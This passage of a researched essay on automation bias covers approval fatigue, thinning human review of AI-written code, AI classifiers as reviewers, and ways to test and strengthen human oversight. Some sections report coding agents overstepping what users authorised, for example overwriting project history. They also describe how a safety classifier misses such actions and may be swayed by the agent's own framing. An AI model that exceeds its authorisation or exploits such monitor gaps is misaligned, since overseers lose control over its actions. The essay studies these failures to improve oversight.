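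Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so many requests. But part of it may reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked through requests quickly would have reached the fiftieth sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether it timed the dangerous command at random.

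The 13.6% is much better evidence of poor checking than the 97%, but it has no baseline. Nobody asked similar testers whether the same commands were dangerous, so we can't tell how many of these testers failed to read the command and how many read it without recognising the danger. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace most permission requests by default.

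That check, an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They blocked six, so the commands it missed were probably also harder for testers to catch.

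### Three times as much code to review

Even if nobody reads the permission requests, a colleague may still catch a mistake in the pull request, but how well this works depends on how many pull requests there are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

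The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for trends that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to developers' use of AI. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

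The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to the work:

| Human review | Earlier, for every 100 pull requests | By April 2026, when there were 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
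| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes as before were merged without any human review. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Despite the lost human review, the company's merge and revert rates changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These rates alone don't show that the lost review was unnecessary.

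The merge rate can't show that, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they approved everything unread, it would be close to 100%. Reverts are more informative, since careless review should let through more changes that someone has to undo. He and colleagues reasonably treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they had no data on remaining defects, failures in use or how hard the code would be to maintain. The insurer's mistake might go unnoticed until American customers complained, and a developer would then probably write a new fix instead of undoing the old one.

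The rates may have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, because the agents' code needed less correction, or because human review had never caught many serious faults. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which faults were in the code when it reached the reviewers.

The fall in comments does not establish automation bias either. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, and a reviewer with twice as many changes and no more hours may lack the time. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those with the company's "created by AI" label received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Reviewers who simply trusted the AI would not have produced that pattern.

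Data from other projects are similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Review was much rarer for people who operate fleets of agents, at 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout and below 30% overall. But in early 2024, before such agents were in use, the rate for the same category of people was only about 50%, so some of them were already working without review.

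Reviewers may also be choosing which changes to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that most projects merge almost nothing unreviewed. In the projects that do merge unreviewed changes, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rates varied only between 8% and 14%. Skipping agents' test changes looks like a sensible use of limited attention, since a faulty test does not directly harm a customer, but it would have been the wrong choice for the insurer, whose mistake was easiest to see in a test.

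### A second model as reviewer

If people can't read everything, a company can have another model read it, since a model doesn't tire. Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers on planted commands. It did less well on real cases, letting through 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic had collected in which Claude Code went beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends the classifier to people who would otherwise skip the checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

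The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results the commands returned. When Anthropic included these, the classifier performed worse on the test of overstepping. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced the classifier's decisions. It may also influence a human reviewer who starts with the agent's summary.

A reviewing model can also defer to other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models short program functions and asked whether each had a security flaw. Half had a known flaw, and the other half were repaired versions of the same code. Many of the functions came with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, but in others the researchers had inserted a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The models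 could detect either by reading the code. For example, one false assurance cited a check on a line that had none.

The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms did not make it less accurate on the repaired functions. It correctly cleared 67% of them with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because an alarm made it look for the check, which it then found. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but perhaps as few as 28% of the false assurances.

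Liu and Gao then tested seven other models and again found that false assurances moved verdicts more than false alarms did. Flaw recognition fell significantly in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 percentage points. The pattern resembles an omission error, although here the tool gave an explicit reassurance.

The models could often check the notes against the code. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to compare each note with the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They therefore tried making this comparison a separate step before the review. On functions the model had not seen, the extra step raised the share of flaws it recognized despite false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could be chance. Simply telling the reviewing model to treat assurances as unproven had seemed to help even more at first, but most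 of the gain disappeared on new functions.

The experiment shows that a second reviewer may add less than its formal independence suggests. If the insurer's reviewing model reads "all 212 tests pass" and accepts it, it has repeated the agent's mistake, much as the second Patriot battery repeated the first one's. The results do not give an error rate for the reviewers that companies use. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves and showed the models each function in isolation. Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that current systems often use, and none came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

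If the colleague who has to approve the merge then sees the reviewing model's verdict, "no problems found", beside the pull request, she has less reason to open the three rewritten tests. We can't tell from He and colleagues' data how often this happens, because automated review spread at the same time as the workload grew. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving all reviewers the same changes and the same amount of time, but showing the AI's verdict to only some of them.

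## What reduces over-reliance, and by how much?

After the flood claim, the insurer could tell its officers to distrust the score. They would then accept fewer wrong scores, but they might also reject more of the right ones. An officer who rejected every score would never over-rely on any. We therefore need to measure both how much a remedy improves people's decisions when the system is wrong and how much it worsens them when the system is right.

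Suppose a remedy raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points on the cases the system gets wrong and lowers it by *h* points on the cases it gets right. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the remedy improves accuracy overall when

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (g + h).

A remedy that raises people's accuracy by 20 points when the system is wrong, and lowers it by one point when the system is right, is worth using if the system is wrong in more than about 5% of cases. If the loss is five points, the threshold rises to 20%. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally harmful. They are lower where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

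### A second person

Many organisations ask two people to check important decisions, as airlines do with two pilots in a cockpit. Skitka tested this in the second of her NASA studies. Of 144 students, 48 used the flight simulator alone and 96 worked in pairs. The tasks were the same as in her first experiment, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, one student used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map, but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties.

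Adding a second person did not significantly change either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If one person misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each size, Skitka would very probably have detected an improvement that large, but could have missed a small one.

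People may watch less carefully when they know someone else is watching too. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Her own experiment can't show whether students watched less carefully in pairs, because the multiplication problems may have kept the second student too busy to help. In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots working in pairs still made both kinds of error, but the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

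An insurer that required a second officer's signature might also reduce over-reliance less than it expected. If the second officer sees the same score and knows that her colleague has approved it, she has two reasons to agree but no new evidence.

### Reminders and training

In the same experiment, half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive from the aid. This had no significant effect, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a word that appears every time.

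Skitka also gave the crews three different kinds of instruction:

| What the crews learned before the flight | Wrong directives followed, of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people who use such aids tend to make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid in certain ways | 2.59 |

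Crews who had learned about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong directives than crews given the ordinary instructions. Skitka concludes that merely telling crews they must check had no impact. But crews told to check did follow slightly fewer wrong directives on average than those given the ordinary instructions, so telling them may have had an effect too small for her to detect.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors. One plausible reason is that a directive from the aid prompts people to check, but when the aid misses an event, they can catch it only if they have been watching the gauges the whole time. Similarly, a claims officer who has taken a course on automation bias might open more of the files that the score marks in red but still ignore those it marks in green.

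The training required few resources, but the result has two weaknesses. Skitka described the errors to the students shortly before she counted them, so we don't know whether the benefit would last for months. She also did not report how often the trained crews rejected correct directives, and someone who had become suspicious of every message would have done well on the measure she used. Such suspicion took little time in this task, because a glance at a gauge was enough to check a message, but it could take much more in a job where each check lasts ten minutes.

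Training may reduce automation bias without preventing it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states in its abstract that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick write in the abstract of their journal article on the crew study that training "successfully reduced" commission errors, but the trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

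### Practice with an aid that fails

Experiencing an aid's failures might reduce over-reliance more than a warning does. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with a space-capsule simulation. It analysed data from 23 engineering students, who had spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, the students learned to use an aid that raised an alarm when it detected a fault and then proposed a diagnosis.

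The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, the aid then worked perfectly for about half of them. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they found out about the misses.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. This is one of the largest effects of any remedy for automation bias, but the second group was so small that 18% of it was two people. That group had also looked at more readings while no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

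The advantage was gone when the aid missed another fault, three faults later. Eighteen per cent of the practised group and 22% of the others failed to notice it. The students who had only been warned had presumably learned from the first miss. Practice with failures therefore mainly protects people against the first failure they meet at work. This is valuable if that failure could destroy a reactor, but much less so if the system fails every day and people find out each time.

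The lesson was also narrow. The students had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but they did not conclude that it could also misidentify one. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students in both groups had been opening about 60% of the readings they needed to check each diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey's group that found the opposite pattern: students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at more readings while the aid was silent.

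Such training should therefore include each kind of failure that people may have to catch. The insurer could give new officers some practice claims with a wrongly high score and others with a wrongly low one, and tell them afterwards which were which. The main drawbacks are the time this takes and the work of inventing realistic failures. Officers may also learn the wrong failure rate. If two in ten practice scores are wrong but only one in 1,000 is wrong at work, a conscientious officer may check far too much at first, or decide after a month without seeing an error that the training was unrealistic.

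### Having to explain the decision

People might check more if they expected to have to justify their decisions. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability in work with automation, by Skitka and colleagues (2000) and Shah and Bliss (2017). Wilkins reports that accountability reduced omission and commission errors in both, but leaves out the trials with pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which imposed accountability made no significant difference.

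It is unclear how large the effect would be in an ordinary office. Wilkins points out that in earlier work the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed nearby during the experiment, which few managers can do. Most of the experiments were also short, so they can't show whether people remain careful after several weeks in which nobody asks them for an explanation.

Wilkins therefore ran an experiment with 40 people who played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: how many resources the player shared, the player's score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the thesis's measure of accountability. The comparison also probably overstates the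 effect that accountability would have at work, because employees seldom believe that nobody is recording what they do. The game tested cooperation and not the detection of wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about over-reliance.

Who asks for the explanation probably matters too. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. A claims officer knows her audience, and if she has to justify only her disagreements with the score, accountability may make her agree with it more often. Her manager could avoid this by picking decisions at random and asking her to justify agreements as well as disagreements.

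### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing changes the order of the work, whereas the remedies so far are meant to change the person. People have to think about a case, or at least have the chance to, before they see the system's answer. Much of the later discussion of this idea starts from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021).

The researchers showed photographs of meals to online workers and analysed the results of 199 of them. Each worker had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In a quarter of the photographs it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong one. The ingredient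 missing from the list was visible in the photograph, so workers could catch the error by comparing the two.

Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to answer first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two because the researchers did not report it separately.

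| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (3 of 12 questions) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (9 of 12 questions) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Workers who saw the AI's suggestion at once followed its wrong choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Even with cognitive forcing, people did far worse on these questions than they would have with no AI. The explanations did not protect them. The carbohydrate and flavour figures were correct, but they described replacements for the wrong ingredient.

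The middle row suggests that forcing also made people slightly less likely to benefit from correct advice. One reason may be that some of the workers who had to click for a suggestion never looked at it. With a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of about five when it was right, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 21% of questions. That threshold is very rough because the averages have margins of error of several points. The true loss could be zero, in which case forcing would help at any error rate. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy over all the questions, so the experiment gives an employer with a fairly reliable system little reason to expect better decisions overall.

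Workers also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings would be a poor way to choose between designs.

The benefit also varied between workers, whom the researchers divided by how much they enjoyed demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups choose the right ingredient to remove. Those who enjoyed such thinking more did so 29% of the time, up from 8%, and the rest 26% of the time, up from 9%. But when they also had to find the best replacement, the first group improved from 2% to 11% and the second only from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

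Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Their results are therefore better evidence for forcing designs in general than for any one of them, such as making people answer first.

### Who should go first?

Two later experiments with medical participants directly compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, and neither found an advantage in having the person answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary medical sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Both groups could see a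 table comparing the clinician's diagnoses with the AI's, with criticisms of each.

Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary sources alone, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 points in favour of it going first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

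This does not show that seeing the AI's opinion first reduces over-reliance. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, and the AI alone averaged about 87%, so a physician who copied it would have scored well. An order that encouraged physicians to defer could therefore raise scores in this trial but lower them in one where the AI was often wrong. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues recognise that these 12 cases need to be weighed against the gains, since a few serious mistakes could harm patients more than many small improvements help them.

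The trial also found that when physicians pasted in their own answers, the AI tended to repeat them, even though its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first and in 3% when the AI did. If the physician takes this agreement as confirmation, the second opinion is worse than none. A developer can prevent the copying by having the system finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

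The heart-sound experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had fixed the verdicts in advance. Even so, the people who answered first did worse when every verdict was wrong.

The results may differ because the tasks differed in how easily people could resolve a disagreement with the system. Someone who has identified rice in a photograph but doesn't find it on the AI's list can look again and settle the question. A doctor who hears a normal heart and sees the verdict "abnormal" can replay the recording, but if the sound is ambiguous, the disagreement may only make her doubt her own hearing. Recording a first answer gives a person something to compare with the system's answer, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

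An organisation may still want people to answer first, because their first answers provide an unassisted baseline. In the 2026 trial, answering first added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. Only the minute-and-a-half difference was statistically significant.

### Explanations that make errors easy to see

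An explanation might help a person settle such a disagreement, but only if reading it is easier than working out the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. In the first of five studies, 340 online workers chose which of four exits led out of each maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the workers saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

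The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without an explanation, people relied more on wrong suggestions as the mazes got harder. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos had predicted that it would also help in the medium mazes, so the result only partly supports the theory.

The theory is close to the cost model for checking. Anyone can solve a small maze in seconds, so the highlighted path saves little effort. In a large maze, it replaces a long search with following a line and looking for a wall. Accuracy also rose across all the large mazes, even though the AI was right in four out of five of them, so the explanation can't have worked merely by making people reject more suggestions. This is an important advantage over general warnings.

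Real explanations seldom make errors as easy to see as the maze paths did. Those paths always showed the AI's actual route, and any error in the answer was visible in them. In the meal experiment, by contrast, a worker could study every figure in the explanation and find nothing wrong. The written summary of the flood claim has the same weakness.

Before adding explanations, a developer could therefore take a set of known errors and check what a careful reader would see in the explanation of each. If explanations of wrong answers look just like those of right ones, readers cannot use them to spot the errors. The format also matters. Vasconcelos designed written explanations that listed the steps as "left, up, right, up", which contain the same path but force the reader to trace it square by square.

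### Bringing the evidence closer

For the insurer, the nearest equivalent to the highlighted path would be a link from the stored date to its source on the form. The officer would click on "5 March" and see the customer's handwritten "03/05" enlarged. A link to the whole file would be much less useful, because she would have to find the date herself. In a medical system, the link could lead to the part of a scan that the software had classified as abnormal.

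Such a link makes checking cheaper. In the earlier example, a check cost one pound and was worthwhile if the score was wrong on more than 1.25% of claims. If a link cut the cost to ten pence and checks still revealed the same share of errors, checking would be worthwhile above 0.125%. An officer who bore only a tenth of the loss would have a selfish reason to check above 1.25%, down from 12.5%.

However, the link may not reveal the same share of errors. An officer who expects the month first will read "03/05" as 5 March, just as the software did. The source of a mistake can be the least helpful place to check, because it contains whatever caused the mistake. Seeing the plumber's invoice beside the form would help her more.

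Designers can also put facts that must be consistent with each other on the same display. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this idea for industrial control rooms and called it "ecological interface design". The display shows the physical constraints on a process. For example, the water flowing into a tank, minus the water flowing out, must equal the change in the amount in the tank. If the display shows all three quantities and they do not balance, the operator can see that there is a leak or a faulty sensor, even if every valve light indicates "closed". The method requires a sensor for each quantity and an operator who understands why the quantities should balance.

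Insurance claims have constraints too, because events happen in a certain order. The claims screen could place the main dates on a line:

1. Cover begins on 1 March.
2. The pipe bursts on 5 March.
3. The plumber writes the invoice on 3 May.

The officer would then see a customer who had apparently left a burst pipe in her kitchen for two months. The officer might take this as further evidence of fraud, so the display would not guarantee the right decision, but it would give her a specific reason to recheck the form or ring the customer. On an ordinary claim, where the plumber came within a day or two, the same line would show nothing odd, and she could accept a correct score without extra work.

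## How can one test whether an overseer catches errors?

Suppose the insurer adds the line of dates to its claims screen, and officers begin to overrule the system on 3.4% of claims instead of 1%. They could be catching more errors, or they could be rejecting correct recommendations because the new display confuses them. The override rate (the share of outputs that people overrule) and the agreement rate (the share that they accept) can't distinguish between these explanations, because both are calculated without checking whether the system was right.

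### The same rate, good or bad

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how little can be learned from these rates. In its example, an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. All ten final decisions are right if she rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if she rejects three correct ones. Her agreement rate is 70% in both cases. Someone who rejected 30% of recommendations at random would get 58% of decisions right on average.

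When there are only two possible decisions, each correct override adds one right decision and each mistaken override removes one. If the system's accuracy is *a* and people overrule a share *o* of its outputs, their final accuracy therefore lies between a − o and a + o, as long as they overrule no more outputs than the system gets wrong. If a system is right on 95% of claims and officers overrule 3.4%, the range is 91.6% to 98.4%. The officers could have done anything from cutting the system's errors by about two thirds to increasing them by the same amount.

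A very high override rate is more informative. If officers overrule more claims than the system gets wrong, some of their overrides must be mistaken. If they overrule more than twice as many, their decisions must be less accurate than the system's. For a system that is 95% accurate, this happens when the override rate is above 10%. But no override rate can prove that oversight is good, and setting a target could make it worse. An officer expected to overrule 5% of claims, because the system is wrong on 5%, could meet the target by picking claims at random. Errors would then rise from 50 to about 95 per 1,000 claims.

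### Errors accepted and errors added

To learn more, the insurer needs claims for which it knows the right decision. Suppose it has 1,000 of them, and one officer's decisions look like this:

| | Officer accepts | Officer overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| System wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The commission error rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. The share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns is 19 out of 950, or 2%. This second rate is small, but it applies to 19 times as many claims. The officer corrects 15 errors and adds 19, so the total rises from 50 to 54.

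Her work may still be worthwhile. If each error she corrects would have done twice as much harm as each one she adds, the 15 corrections outweigh the 19 mistakes. With the same two rates, she would also reduce the number of errors if the system were wrong on more than 6.25% of claims.

An officer makes a commission error by following the system's advice despite available evidence against it, so the test should use claims whose files the officer can open. The insurer should also count wrongly high and wrongly low scores separately, because the low ones test for omission errors, which the training in Skitka's study did not reduce.

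Combining the two rates into one score can hide whether people catch errors, the result that matters most for oversight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the overall score might think the explanations had helped people catch errors.

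### What the overseer would have decided alone

The officer accepted 35 wrong outputs, but she might have made some of those mistakes without the system. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people record a judgement before they see the advice and a final decision afterwards. They then calculate two measures:

- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which her final decision is still right.
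- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which her final decision is right.

Both measures leave out cases in which the person's first judgement already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement. This avoids a problem with the figures for West Point cadets "rejecting" correct advice, which seem to include cadets who agreed with the AI from the start.

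Suppose the officer's first judgements were right on 800 of the 1,000 claims, including 30 of the 50 that the system got wrong. She kept her correct judgement on 15 of those 30, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. The other 20 wrong outputs matched mistakes she had already made. Her 70% commission error rate therefore consists of 15 errors she made by switching to the system's answer and 20 she would have made anyway. A different display might help with the first group, and better training in judging claims might help with the second.

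Of the 950 claims that the system got right, she was wrong at first on 180 and switched to the right decision on 161 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 89%. She wrongly overturned the system on the other 19.

Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 199 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it.

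| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first judgements | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw only the verdict switched in 29.6% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, so they kept 70.4% of their wrong answers, compared with 71.9% of their right ones. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice, but keeping wrong answers almost as often looks more like stubbornness than judgement. With the highlighted words, people kept 61% of their wrong answers and 69% of their right ones, so they told good advice from bad slightly better.

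Other explanations may improve one measure at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

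Recording a judgement first has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many jobs nobody decides independently before seeing the AI's advice. An officer who normally sees the score at once might behave differently in the test. The insurer could instead have her judge the same claims without the score some weeks earlier, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. She may then change some answers for reasons unrelated to the system, however.

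### Better than the system, or no worse than people alone

Even with accurate error rates, one still has to decide how good an overseer must be. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people without it. The same pair can meet one criterion and fail the other. In the table, the first row shows the officer described above, and the second shows an invented case in which the system has begun to fail.

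| Right decisions per 1,000 | System alone | People alone | Officer with system | Better than the system? | No worse than people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working system | 950 | 800 | 946 | No | Yes |
| Failing system | 600 | 800 | 750 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the insurer would make slightly fewer errors if it let the system decide. In the second row, the officer corrects many of the system's errors, but the insurer would do better to switch the system off. The heart-sound participants were in a similar position after the first block.

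The criteria also suit different situations. The first is for a company that already uses a system and wants to know whether a human check adds accuracy, and the second is for one that already employs people and is thinking of giving them a system. But passing the second doesn't show that anyone is checking, because an officer who accepted every output of the working system would get 950 claims right and pass easily.

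A stricter standard requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this result. Di Santi and Florida turn the comparison into an index. They subtract the better of the two solo performances from the pair's performance, then divide the difference by that better solo performance. For the officer with the working system, the index is (946 − 950) / 950, or about −0.4%. Neither group in the hotel experiment met the standard. Final accuracy with highlighted words was higher than the AI's 50%, but not significantly higher than people's own accuracy.

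### Planting errors among real cases

An insurer usually doesn't know which of today's outputs are wrong, since it would otherwise correct them. It can still test its overseers by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports have used this method for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the security officer notices it and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the inserted images.

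The insurer could do something similar with a copy of a settled claim. It would change the stored date so that the score was wrong, leave the plumber's invoice in the file and put the claim in an officer's queue. It would then record her decision, tell her about the test and stop any letter from going out. It would also need claims on which the score was known to be right, because an officer who overruled everything would catch every planted error.

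*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends such tests to executives who report human oversight as a safeguard, and says they should also set thresholds at which the machine must defer. To set these sensibly, they need to know how much a test result proves.

Suppose an officer catches all of *n* seeded errors. If her true miss rate is *m* and each test is independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%, and it is approximately

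m = 3 / n.

An overseer who catches ten errors out of ten could still have a true miss rate of about 26%. She would need to catch about 60 in a row to show that her miss rate is below 5%, and about 300 in a row to show that it is below 1%. If she misses one, she would need to catch 92 out of 93 to show that it is below 5%.

An officer who reviews 40 claims an hour, eight hours a day, with one seeded error per 200 claims, will see 60 seeded errors in about 38 working days. The insurer could get an answer sooner by pooling its officers' results, but the average might hide one officer who misses nearly every error. The seeded errors also need to be of different kinds, because an officer who always spots a reversed date may never notice a forged receipt.

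### When errors are rare

People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of images. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. Professionals also miss rare targets more often, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which cites studies of radiologists and airport security officers.

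*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains how this happens. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. An officer checking a reliable system is also looking for something rare, so she probably behaves similarly, although these studies concern searches without automated advice.

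Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real targets are present in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A test in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore greatly overestimate how many errors people will catch at work.

Seeded errors make errors more common, so they change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. Mixing in extra trials with known targets and feedback helped students find the real targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets with the extra trials and 68.0% without them, and they did not raise significantly more false alarms with the extra trials.

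This side effect is useful, but it means a month of testing may not predict how officers will perform after the testing stops. The benefit was also narrow. When students searched for both a T and an O, and every extra trial contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. The extra trials made up a quarter of the total, far more than most workplaces could accept, so the benefit might be smaller with one seeded error in 200 cases.

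### When the test is easier than the job

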